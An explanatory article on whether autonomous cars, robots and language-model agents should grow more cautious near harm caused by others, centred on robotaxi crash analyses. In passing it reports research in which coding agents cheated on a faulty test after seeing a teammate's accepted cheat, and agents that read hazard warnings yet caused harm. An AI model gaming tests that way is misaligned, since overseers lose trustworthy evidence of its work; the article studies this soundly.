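# Heightened caution for AI agents near harm caused by others

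## What it means to be more cautious near harm caused by others

A machine with heightened caution near harm caused by others temporarily becomes more careful when it detects that somebody else is causing harm nearby, or is about to. Designers can build this behavior into machines that act with some independence, such as driverless cars, robots and software agents. Road safety researchers, roboticists and people who work on groups of AI agents study parts of the subject, mostly under other names.

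A road accident is a simple example. Two cars travel side by side toward a crosswalk, and the car in the left lane hits a pedestrian. The driver in the right lane has done nothing wrong and has a clear lane ahead, so they could carry on at the same speed. A careful driver would probably ease off the accelerator, look for where the pedestrian went and get ready to stop.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concluded that such a mishap in the next lane "should not be ignored", because nobody can predict how it will unfold. He added that another road user's fault does not excuse the automated car from reacting reasonably. Companies that build such cars accept at least the general idea. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues,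 2025), written largely at the robotaxi company Waymo, builds on an older notion of "roadmanship", which covers creating no hazards and responding well to those that others create.

*Third-party harm* is harm that someone other than the agent is causing or about to cause, and in which the agent has so far played no part. An agent is any person or machine that chooses its own actions. *Heightened caution* is a temporary shift to slower, more reversible or more closely supervised action in response to nearby third-party harm. The *trigger* is the observation that starts heightened caution, and the *release condition* is what must be true before the agent returns to normal behavior. For the driver in the right lane, the trigger is seeing the impact. A sensible release condition might be that the driver knows where the pedestrian and the other car have come to rest, and has passed them both.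 The first definition includes "so far" because the agent can become involved later. If the pedestrian lands in the right lane and the second car hits her too, its driver is now part of the harm and has obligations to her that go well beyond caution.

Caution takes different forms in different machines. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, and it is cautious mostly by driving more slowly and leaving more space. A *language-model agent* is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses tools to edit files, send messages or make purchases. Slowing down does little to make such an agent safer, but it can save a copy before changing a file, draft a message without sending it, or ask a person to approve the next step. Agents of this kind often work in teams and see one another's output through a *shared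 record*, a log or message board that all of them can read. In the experiments on teams of coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the shared record was a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labeled each piece accepted or rejected.

A stated intention to harm someone can be a trigger, even without a physical event. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, gives an example. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but should refuse if the user asks how to do it in order to kill a sister. Claude may then stay "more wary for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user claims to be joking or changes the subject. The release condition is the end of the conversation. Anthropic permits this wariness but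 does not require it.

### Caution, avoidance, rescue and reporting

Heightened caution can begin well before anything is on course to hit the agent. It is easy to confuse with collision avoidance, which begins once something already is.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows why the timing matters. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car struck the child, causing a minor injury. Waymo said that its car braked before the impact and that, according to its model of an attentive human driver, a person would have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that this comparison covers only the reaction once the child is visible, and leaves out whether the car should already have been going slower with other children, a crossing guard and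 several double-parked vehicles in the area.

Koopman calls the danger in such a scene *contextual risk*, meaning that a driver can recognize it from the situation before any object is on a collision course. A *conflict-based model* is a standard that assesses only the response to a specific, visible collision threat. Koopman grants that such models are useful and that the public does not know whether the Waymo had adjusted its driving. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into that question.

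Nobody was causing harm outside the school before the crash, so this was not a case of third-party harm, but the distinction between caution and avoidance still applies. A car can brake very well for a pedestrian thrown into its lane by an impact without having responded to the impact itself. A car that slows when it detects the impact has been cautious, even if nothing then enters its lane and it has nothing to avoid.

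Rescue can require a robot to move toward danger. Kim and Sentis (2018), in *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots*, programmed a humanoid robot, a torso with two arms, to intervene when an object or another robot was about to hit a person. The method estimates the probability that any two bodies in view will collide within a set time. Once that probability passes a threshold, the robot blocks the collision with whichever part of its body is best placed, such as an elbow or a shoulder, while continuing its own task if possible. Kim and Sentis also include an operating mode named "caution", for collisions that are unlikely but still risky enough to matter, in which the robot brings its limbs close to the threatening object without touching it. Heightened caution, by contrast, would more often have the robot slow its arms or draw them back.

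An agent can also be careful without having a duty to rescue anyone. Anthropic makes this explicit for the gravest harms in its document's list of "hard constraints", things Claude must never do whatever the instructions, such as giving serious help to people who want to build biological weapons. These constraints limit Claude's own actions but do not direct it to prevent such attacks by others. Anthropic accepts that this will look wrong in some cases, in exchange for behavior that people can predict. The same document still allows Claude to become warier of the user with the knife.

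Reporting means passing what the agent has seen to someone who can deal with it. It need not involve caution, since an agent can file a report and then go on exactly as before. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written merely to get past the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the test. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, it reported the faulty test, though not the teammate. Vaid counted cheats and reports but did not measure whether Claude also began to check its teammates' work more closely. An agent can also be cautious without reporting, like a driver who slows down beside a crash, passes it safely and alerts nobody.

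Written rules for robots sometimes treat stopping work, helping and reporting as separate duties, so a robot could fulfill any one of them and break the other two. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve robot behavior, includes a list of such rules. One requires a robot to suspend or abort its main objective when necessary to avoid harm to others, another forbids it to abandon beings in distress, and a third requires it to report dangerous situations to higher authorities.

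### Why someone else's harm can matter to an uninvolved agent

If the agent did not cause the harm and has no duty to stop it, any case for changing its behavior must rest on other reasons. There are three to consider, and they do not always apply together.

Harm caused by others may spread. Traffic engineers call this a *secondary crash*, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define as a crash that results from an earlier one, either at the scene or in the queue behind it. On July 26, 2026, a car on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*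 summarizes, the Waymo was under automated control and carrying two riders, who alleged injuries. The crash shows that being in another lane, even one going the other way, is weak protection. It does not show that caution would have helped, since the Waymo may have had no time to respond.

Harm can reach a robot in much the same way. In the scene Kim and Sentis use to explain their work, a mobile robot is heading for a person who has not noticed it, and a humanoid is close by. If the robot knocked the person off balance, they could fall against the humanoid's moving arms. Among software agents, harm may spread by example. Vaid found that most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

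Another reason for caution is that machines act on assumptions about how the things around them normally behave, and an accident is a sign that one of those assumptions has failed. This is clearest in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances based on stated assumptions about what other road users may do. As Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explain, models of this type guarantee mathematically that no crash will happen if the assumptions hold and every driver follows the model. A crash nearby therefore means that either some driver is not following the model or one of the assumptions is false. A car alongside cannot immediately determine which. The other driver may be drunk, or the road may be icy, and ice would affect both cars.

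Kim and Sentis's robot relies on a simpler assumption. It predicts where each object will go by assuming that the object keeps its current velocity, apart from random disturbances that average out to zero. An impact breaks this assumption because it pushes the object hard in one direction. A prediction made just before an impact may be useless just after it, so a robot working nearby has good reason to leave more room until it has fresh measurements.

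For a coding agent working in a team, being more cautious often means questioning whether the checks work. Correct code could not pass the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, so an accepted submission was a sign that something was wrong with the grading. An agent that drew this inference would stop treating "accepted" as proof of good work. It is far from certain that agents draw such inferences. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which re-creates incidents involving software agents, examined 164 sessions that ended in harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read tool output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files that were only empty placeholders. When the researchers followed each tool output with a note explaining the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models. The agents in that study caused the harm themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence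 about harm caused by others, but it suggests that an agent can read a warning sign and carry on.

The remaining reason is that actions that are harmless on an ordinary day can make an emergency worse. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a public call to action from July 2026, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The regulator had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Driving down an open street and stopping when the way ahead is unclear are both normally fine, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance does harm. The Cruise robotaxi made its victim's injuries worse by pulling over, which its designers had meant as a safety measure.

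A robot delivery cart that waits in a hospital corridor, as it does every day, can do harm when staff are trying to get a stretcher past. A software agent can do similar damage by carrying out a routine task. If one agent has corrupted a customer database and a second agent runs the nightly backup on schedule, the second agent overwrites the last good copy even though it has followed its instructions perfectly.

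### The evidence available

Direct evidence on heightened caution is scarce. The cleanest test would compare what an agent does in the same situation with and without third-party harm. Few researchers have run that test, and each of the three fields has a different substitute for it.

The evidence from driving comes from real incidents in which people were injured, which investigators and journalists reconstruct afterward. These incidents show that the problem exists and sometimes how a particular car behaved, but they are few, and much of the detail comes from the companies involved. In robotics, the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations. Kim and Sentis tested whether a machine can predict a collision between two other bodies and get in the way. A robot would need at least part of that ability before it could be cautious about such a collision. They did not test whether slowing down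 would have made anyone safer.

Research on language-model agents has the strongest experimental control. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and could change a single label in the shared record while holding the rest fixed, which supports causal claims that a crash report cannot. But the tasks were all programming problems, and the main outcome was whether an agent joined in the cheating, so an agent that declined but otherwise kept working as usual would have counted as a success.

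## Deciding whether an agent should become more cautious

An agent should become more cautious when the harm it can expect to prevent that way is greater than the cost of slowing or stopping. Let *p* be the chance that someone gets hurt if the agent carries on as normal, *r* the share of that chance that caution removes, *L* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of caution. Caution pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

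The downsides of caution include the delay to the agent and everyone behind it, as well as any new danger the caution creates. In April 2024, a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to Zoox's chronology.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a car on an ordinary street has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone in the next ten seconds, and a crash in the next lane raises that chance to one in a thousand. An injury counts as a $1 million loss. Slowing down halves the chance of an injury and costs $1 in delay.

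| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance of injury at normal speed | Chance after slowing | Expected harm avoided | Cost of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Crash in the next lane | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $1 |
| Crash in the next lane, too late for slowing to help | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $1 |

The size of the harm and the cost of slowing are the same in every row, so whether to slow depends on *p* × *r*, the amount by which slowing lowers the probability of injury. With these numbers, slowing is worthwhile when that reduction is larger than one in a million. Beside the crash, the reduction is 500 times that threshold, so a designer could badly misjudge the cost of the delay and still make the right decision.

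The drop can be small even when the danger is high. In the bottom row, caution comes too late to change anything, which may have been true of the Waymo in the Venice Boulevard crash that ABC7 San Francisco covered. Unreliable detection also makes the drop small. If only one alarm in a thousand is for a real crash, the average chance of injury after an alarm is about two in a million, and the benefits of slowing only equal its drawbacks.

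Nobody knows *p* with much precision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, puts a human driver's chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour. Confirming that a driverless car does as well would take more than a million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles at 30 mph. The paper also proves that a car with exactly that accident rate has at least a 13 percent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident. Cars spend very little of their time near other people's crashes, so the risk there is even harder to measure. Designers therefore have to rely partly on judgment, and much of the debate is about whose judgment to copy.

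### The case for reacting to context

Koopman would have an automated vehicle drive like a careful and competent human, who adjusts to the risks apparent in a scene. He contrasts this driver with a machine that travels at the speed limit and brakes hard only when a collision is imminent. For example, someone who has just parked on a busy shopping street will probably get out soon, so a careful driver might slow down or move over within the lane before the door opens, and might do the same merely because someone is sitting in the parked car.

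In these cases, a visible clue raises the rule's *p* a good deal, and the precaution is only a small burden. The other person may also be entirely to blame if something goes wrong, but Koopman argues that blame seldom improves safety, even when it is legally correct. The expected-harm rule supports his view because it has no term for fault. A broken leg is just as bad whoever made the first mistake, and a driver who could have prevented it by giving up a few seconds should have done so.

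There is another reason to hold a machine to this standard. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a human driver approaching a crosswalk with a poor view decides by intuition, case by case, whether to slow down. The developers of an automated car have to settle the trade-off between pedestrian safety and traffic flow in advance for every vehicle they run, so if they leave out a sensible precaution, the whole fleet lacks it.

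### The case against

Driving requires trusting other drivers. A driver who enters an intersection on a green light assumes that cross traffic will stop, and without that assumption could never enter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy road, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. They conclude that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident, and propose instead that a car should never be part of the cause of one. It should also be able to compensate for the "reasonable" mistakes of others, while responsibility for unreasonable mistakes stays with the people who make them.

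Some crashes are also physically unavoidable. A car at 17 mph covers about 25 feet every second, so if someone steps out eight feet ahead, no brakes can prevent a collision. Ordinary streets are full of possible warning signs, such as occupied parked cars, driveways, dogs and people standing near the curb, so after any such crash a critic can find one that the driver supposedly missed. Nearly all of these signs lead to nothing, and a car that slowed for each would make little progress and confuse the drivers around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a safety model that produces such driving isn't useful, because overly defensive cars would block traffic and nobody could deploy them widely.

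Excessive caution could increase the total number of injuries. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas, using crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They estimated that, per mile, Waymos were in 68 percent fewer crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Automated vehicles were unlikely to be the main contributor to the crashes they were in. If extra caution made the service so slow that passengers went back to human drivers, some of them would be in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided.

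This argument rules out reacting to every oddity, but it is much weaker against reacting to strong evidence of danger. A car can have an excellent average over millions of miles and still handle some rare type of scene badly, and the scenes in question are rare by definition. The finding about main contributors is partly about fault, which Koopman wants to set aside. Whether caution would block traffic depends on how often the trigger fires, and a car that slowed only beside actual crashes would hardly delay anyone.

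### What Waymo's model and RSS allow a driver to assume

Waymo's conflict-based model, NIEON ("Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict"), describes an imaginary human driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. When a conflict appears, such as a pedestrian entering the car's path, this driver takes a realistic time to respond and then tries to avoid the collision. Waymo can then compare the result with what its car did. The standard is demanding in one respect, because real drivers often look away from the road at the wrong moment.

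Like any conflict-based model, however, NIEON leaves out how the car was driving before the conflict became visible. If the imaginary driver starts at the same speed as the automated car, an automated car that approaches too fast is compared with a human who is also going too fast, and it can perform better just by reacting faster.

RSS is broader and is intended as a mathematical interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. A driver following RSS may assume that other road users stay within stated limits, such as how hard the car ahead will brake, and must keep enough distance to be safe if they do. One of its basic rules also calls for care where visibility is limited, so a car following RSS may have to slow down beside a parked van before any pedestrian is visible. How much it must slow down depends on the assumed speed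 at which a hidden pedestrian could emerge.

The hard part is choosing the limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave their parameter values to discussion with regulators. A value that suits a normal afternoon may be far too optimistic outside a school, or beside a driver who has just hit someone. The basic idea allows a designer to use more pessimistic values in such places, but the safety guarantee holds only for the values the designer picks.

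### Two crashes in January 2026

The crash near the Santa Monica school is a good test of these views because investigators have published much of the detail. The National Transportation Safety Board released preliminary facts in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove north past five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went around the front of it and ran across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, having left a 15-mph school zone about 40 feet earlier.

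The car did well by Waymo's standard. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to the company, the car braked to under 6 mph before impact, while an attentive human driver in its model would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the Waymo carried less than a fifth of the energy that the modeled human's car would have had.

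Koopman's question is about the Waymo's speed of 17 mph. A rough calculation suggests that at 15 mph, with the same braking, the car would have stopped just short of the point of impact. Under steady braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and 17² − 6² is 253, the square of about 15.9, so a car going slower than about 15.9 mph could have stopped in the same space. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per hundred yards.

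The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance ahead, and she might still have run into a stopped car. It also relies on hindsight, since the fleet would lose those two seconds on every school street where nobody runs out. Even so, two seconds is a short delay near a school at drop-off time, and the expected-harm rule would probably favor accepting it. The Waymo was already 8 mph under the limit, either because it had recognized the scene as risky or because it was still accelerating after the turn. The NTSB's account doesn't establish which. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

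The gap beside the Suburban clearly had limited visibility, so RSS would require care there. Whether 17 mph was careful enough depends on whether the designer assumed that a hidden child would walk or run.

Soon after the collision, on January 28, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school and the presence of young pedestrians. NHTSA said it would also examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

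NHTSA then sent Waymo detailed questions, including how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, how the cars recognize such zones, and how they detect and classify children and groups of children. It also requested video starting 30 seconds before contact, enough to show the car's approach as well as its braking. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. Neither agency has published a finding on whether the car was cautious enough. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary facts, and its final report may not come soon. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's separate inquiry into Waymos that passed stopped school buses to take 12 to 24 months.

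Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked Cadillac in San Francisco, and the Cadillac's driver hurt his hand. Zoox told Mission Local (2026) that he had "suddenly opened" the door, that the robotaxi had identified it and tried to avoid it, and that "contact was unavoidable". Zoox also said that the robotaxi had not struck the man himself. His manager told Mission Local that he was trying to open the door when the robotaxi hit it, so it is unclear how long the door had been moving.

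Zoox's defense is about the time after the door began to move. Koopman asks what was visible earlier, particularly whether the robotaxi could see somebody in the driver's seat. An empty parked car is a weak clue that a door may open, and slowing for every one would be unworkable. Seeing a person inside is a stronger reason for caution, and moving a foot or two to the left has almost no downside if the lane has room. The video that could settle the matter is not public because Zoox said it would share it only with regulators. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540* (2026) records that the police opened an investigation and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed the crash.

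The Zoox crash, like the Santa Monica crash, involved contextual risk rather than third-party harm. Both support the claim that a car should sometimes slow down before a conflict appears, but neither provides evidence about how a car behaves after it detects someone else being hurt.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach that did involve harm caused by another driver. A Waymo was moving slowly to let a pedestrian pass and stopped when a parked car pulled out ahead. The car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. The Waymo had stopped for the car before anyone was hurt, so this was ordinary careful driving, but it meant that the Waymo was stationary when the bicycle hit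 it.

If context alone can justify slowing down, an injury nearby should usually justify it more easily. Cars waiting outside a school can be a reason to slow down because a child might run out. When a person is lying in the next lane, something has already gone wrong, and other people may soon swerve, stop or run into the road to help.

### What the law expects of a driver

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a careful and competent driver. Courts must consider the circumstances the driver should have been aware of, and also any the driver in fact knew about. This second requirement matters for third-party harm, because if a driver saw a collision in the next lane, the court must take that into account when judging how they drove in the next few seconds.

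The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, written with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that roads in Great Britain will be safer overall. The Department for Transport began gathering evidence for the statement in 2025 and planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027. The Act's wording leaves room for disagreement about how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. A company could try to show that its cars meet the standard on average, over all their miles. Koopman thinks the public will want the comparison made crash by crash. A fleet with an excellent average could still fail that test because of a crash outside a school.

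The phrase can also lose much of its meaning when it is turned into a technical test. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, has published models of a "competent and careful" driver. Suryana and colleagues describe them as benchmarks for situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking, with measures such as the time left before a collision. Because these conflicts are already under way, a car could outperform the model in all of them without showing whether it slows down for a risky scene.

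Under the German *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust, drivers who follow the rules may generally rely on others to follow them too, until there are signs that the other person is misbehaving. The principle gives drivers little protection around children. German traffic regulations require drivers to rule out endangering children, older people and people in need of help, particularly by slowing down and being ready to brake. A German court would be very unlikely to accept a driver's argument that the girl in Santa Monica should have looked first.

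The German rule could be used almost unchanged to decide when an agent should become more cautious after someone else causes harm. A driver who has just hit a pedestrian has shown a strong sign of misconduct, so nearby drivers should stop assuming that this car will stay in its lane or brake normally. However, the rule is narrower than heightened caution because it applies only to the person who shows signs of misconduct. A crash may also be a reason to doubt the road surface, or to expect strange behavior from people who have done nothing wrong.

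US negligence law generally requires reasonable care, which courts apply to the facts of each case. Federal rules for automated driving are still developing. According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, NHTSA wants to complete competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends. The "appropriate caution" question in the Santa Monica investigation suggests that the agency could consider context when judging competence.

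### Taking care and coming to the rescue

A duty to take care applies to what an agent is already doing, while a duty to rescue would require it to do something new for someone whose danger it did not create. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the danger would exist if the agent had never been there. If a driver passes a pedestrian lying injured in the next lane, the risk that the car will hit her exists only because the car is on the road, so the driver has a duty of care not to hit her. Her bleeding would be just as serious if the car were not there, so stopping it would be rescue.

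Legal systems agree much more about the duty to act carefully than about the duty to rescue. English law and the law of most US states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. Germany makes it a crime to withhold help in an accident or emergency when the help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person. In all three countries, a driver who passes the scene must drive carefully.

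There are practical reasons for the difference. Any driver can take care, and it usually takes a few seconds. Rescue can take much longer and may need skills that the rescuer lacks, and a clumsy attempt can make an injury worse. These reasons are stronger for a robotaxi, which has no hands and may not be able to tell an injured person from a bag of trash. A designer can therefore require the car to slow down and leave space beside an injured person without requiring it to give first aid.

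An agent's responsibilities change once it is involved in the harm. In California, for example, a driver involved in a crash that injures someone must stop and give reasonable assistance. A driverless car needs people elsewhere to meet part of such a duty. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police.

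## A worked example: the Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

The Cruise crash allows an unusually detailed test of the case for caution, because the robotaxi recorded where everyone was and how fast they were moving. Cruise (2024) published the results of an outside investigation in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which is mostly about what Cruise told regulators. An appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzes the crash, although Cruise blacked out many passages as confidential. Koopman combined the timings from both into one sequence, and advised readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible.

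### The last eight seconds

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. The light turned green, and both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman then stepped into that crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking.

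The table counts time in seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed | Trigger available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the robotaxi's lane | 5.5 mph | No |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph | No |
| −4.8 s | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | Just under 15 mph | Yes |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph | Yes |
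| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | Yes |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi loses continuous track of her | 17.6 mph | Already past |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph | Yes, but only for emergency braking |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph | Too late |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph | Too late |

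The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reads that duty as applying whatever the traffic signals show. He thinks a slower approach might have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. When the robotaxi sped up, nobody was yet about to harm her, so this was contextual risk and not third-party harm.

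The first trigger came at −4.8 seconds, when the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the planning software compared each path with the robotaxi's own route but did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other. No other part of the program used the predicted paths to check for that collision.

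This was weak evidence on its own, because people often walk in front of moving cars and drivers nearly always brake. A tenth of a second later the evidence was stronger, because the woman had stopped with traffic in front of her and the Nissan was still accelerating. Koopman points out that if she had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back across the robotaxi's lane to reach the sidewalk. So a driver in the right lane had reason to be careful even without imagining that the Nissan would throw her into that lane. The robotaxi shifted slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of her, and continued to speed up.

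At −2.9 seconds the Nissan hit the woman a few feet from the robotaxi, and one of the robotaxi's cameras captured the impact, so the harm no longer had to be predicted. She was on the Nissan's hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds, while the Nissan swerved left into the oncoming lane and back to the right. During this time the robotaxi held its speed for a little over a second and then began to accelerate gently.

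By −0.78 seconds the woman was on the ground in front of the robotaxi, and its task had changed from being cautious to avoiding a collision. A conflict-based model could start timing at this point and measure only how quickly the robotaxi braked. The robotaxi took about half a second to command any braking and slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

### What slowing down would have achieved

The author calculated the stopping distances below from the published speeds and times. They compare a car that brakes in response to the Nissan hitting the woman with one that waits until she is in its lane.

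At the moment of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi was traveling at 17.6 mph, or 7.87 meters per second. Its distance from the place where it later hit her is the sum of three parts:

- from −2.9 to −1.5 seconds, at 7.87 m/s: 1.4 × 7.87 = 11.0 m
- from −1.5 to −0.78 seconds, at about 8.0 m/s: 0.72 × 8.0 = 5.8 m
- from −0.78 seconds to contact, using Exponent's figure: 6.55 m

The total is about 23.3 m. Suppose that the robotaxi takes a full second to respond to the impact and then brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking:

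- distance covered during the delay: 1 × 7.87 = 7.9 m
- distance covered while braking: 7.87² ÷ (2 × 3) = 10.3 m
- total: 18.2 m

By the time the woman lands in its lane, the robotaxi has slowed to about 10 mph, and it stops about 5 m short of her. It could have waited 1.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

The same response is useless if it begins when she lands. The robotaxi is then traveling at 18.4 mph, or 8.23 m/s, with 6.55 m left:

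- distance covered during the delay: 1 × 8.23 = 8.2 m
- distance covered while braking: 8.23² ÷ (2 × 3) = 11.3 m
- total: 19.5 m

That is three times the distance available, and the robotaxi reaches her before the one-second delay is over. Even with no delay it hits her, because braking alone takes 11.3 m. To stop within 6.55 m, the robotaxi has to brake immediately, at an average of 8.23² ÷ (2 × 6.55) = 5.2 m/s².

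| Response | Distance available | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking, 1 second after the Nissan's impact | 23.3 m | 18.2 m | Stops about 5 m short |
| Ordinary braking, 1 second after she lands | 6.55 m | 19.5 m | Hits her before braking starts |
| Ordinary braking, the instant she lands | 6.55 m | 11.3 m | Hits her at about 12 mph |
| Emergency braking from −0.25 seconds, when the software commanded it | 2.1 m | About 4 m at the limit of the tires | Cannot stop in time |

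Exponent calculated that, allowing for brake lag, a braking command could have prevented contact as late as −0.78 seconds. At that point, the robotaxi would have had to brake hard with no time to deliberate. Reacting to the Nissan's impact would have given it another 2.1 seconds, enough to decide more slowly and brake more gently.

A still milder response might have worked if it had come earlier. When the woman got stuck at −4.7 seconds, the robotaxi was traveling at 15 mph (6.7 m/s), about 36 m from the point of contact. If it had stopped accelerating then and held that speed, it would have covered 26 m by the time she landed, leaving 10 m. The real robotaxi's half-second delay before braking would have used up nearly 4 m of that, and the remaining 6 m is slightly more than a hard stop from 15 mph requires. The margin is only about a meter, which is within the error of the estimate, but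 this precaution requires no braking until someone is in the lane.

These results assume that the woman would have landed in the same place and stayed there. They also leave out any vehicle close behind, whose driver might not have been ready for the robotaxi to slow. Ordinary braking makes a rear-end crash less likely than an emergency stop does. Under the expected-harm rule, a few seconds' delay mattered very little compared with the danger to a person who had just been hit.

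### Cruise's defense

Cruise said the robotaxi ["unavoidably struck her"]. The company's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning one so rare that it is weak evidence of ordinary performance. Staff prepared a similar answer for NHTSA, saying it was not reasonable to expect that the Nissan would speed up and hit the pedestrian, and that she would then flip over it into the robotaxi's lane.

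The best-known version of this defense comes from messages that Cruise staff exchanged after meeting California's Department of Motor Vehicles on October 3. Luu transcribed them in published notes on the investigation. The company's deputy general counsel thought it "a little unrealistic" for regulators to suggest that the car should predict another vehicle's collision and brake. A vice president for government affairs replied that the regulators "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed, although such a collision had happened the night before the meeting. Neither was an engineer assessing what the software could do.

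Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. His argument doesn't depend on anyone predicting the exact path of this woman's fall. Cruise's prepared answer makes the crash sound improbable by combining several unlikely events, but the first of them had already happened by −2.9 seconds. After that, it was only necessary to recognize that a person hit by a car a few feet away could end up almost anywhere. Four days after the crash, he said in Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) that a reasonable driver who sees something terrible on the road slows down as a precaution.

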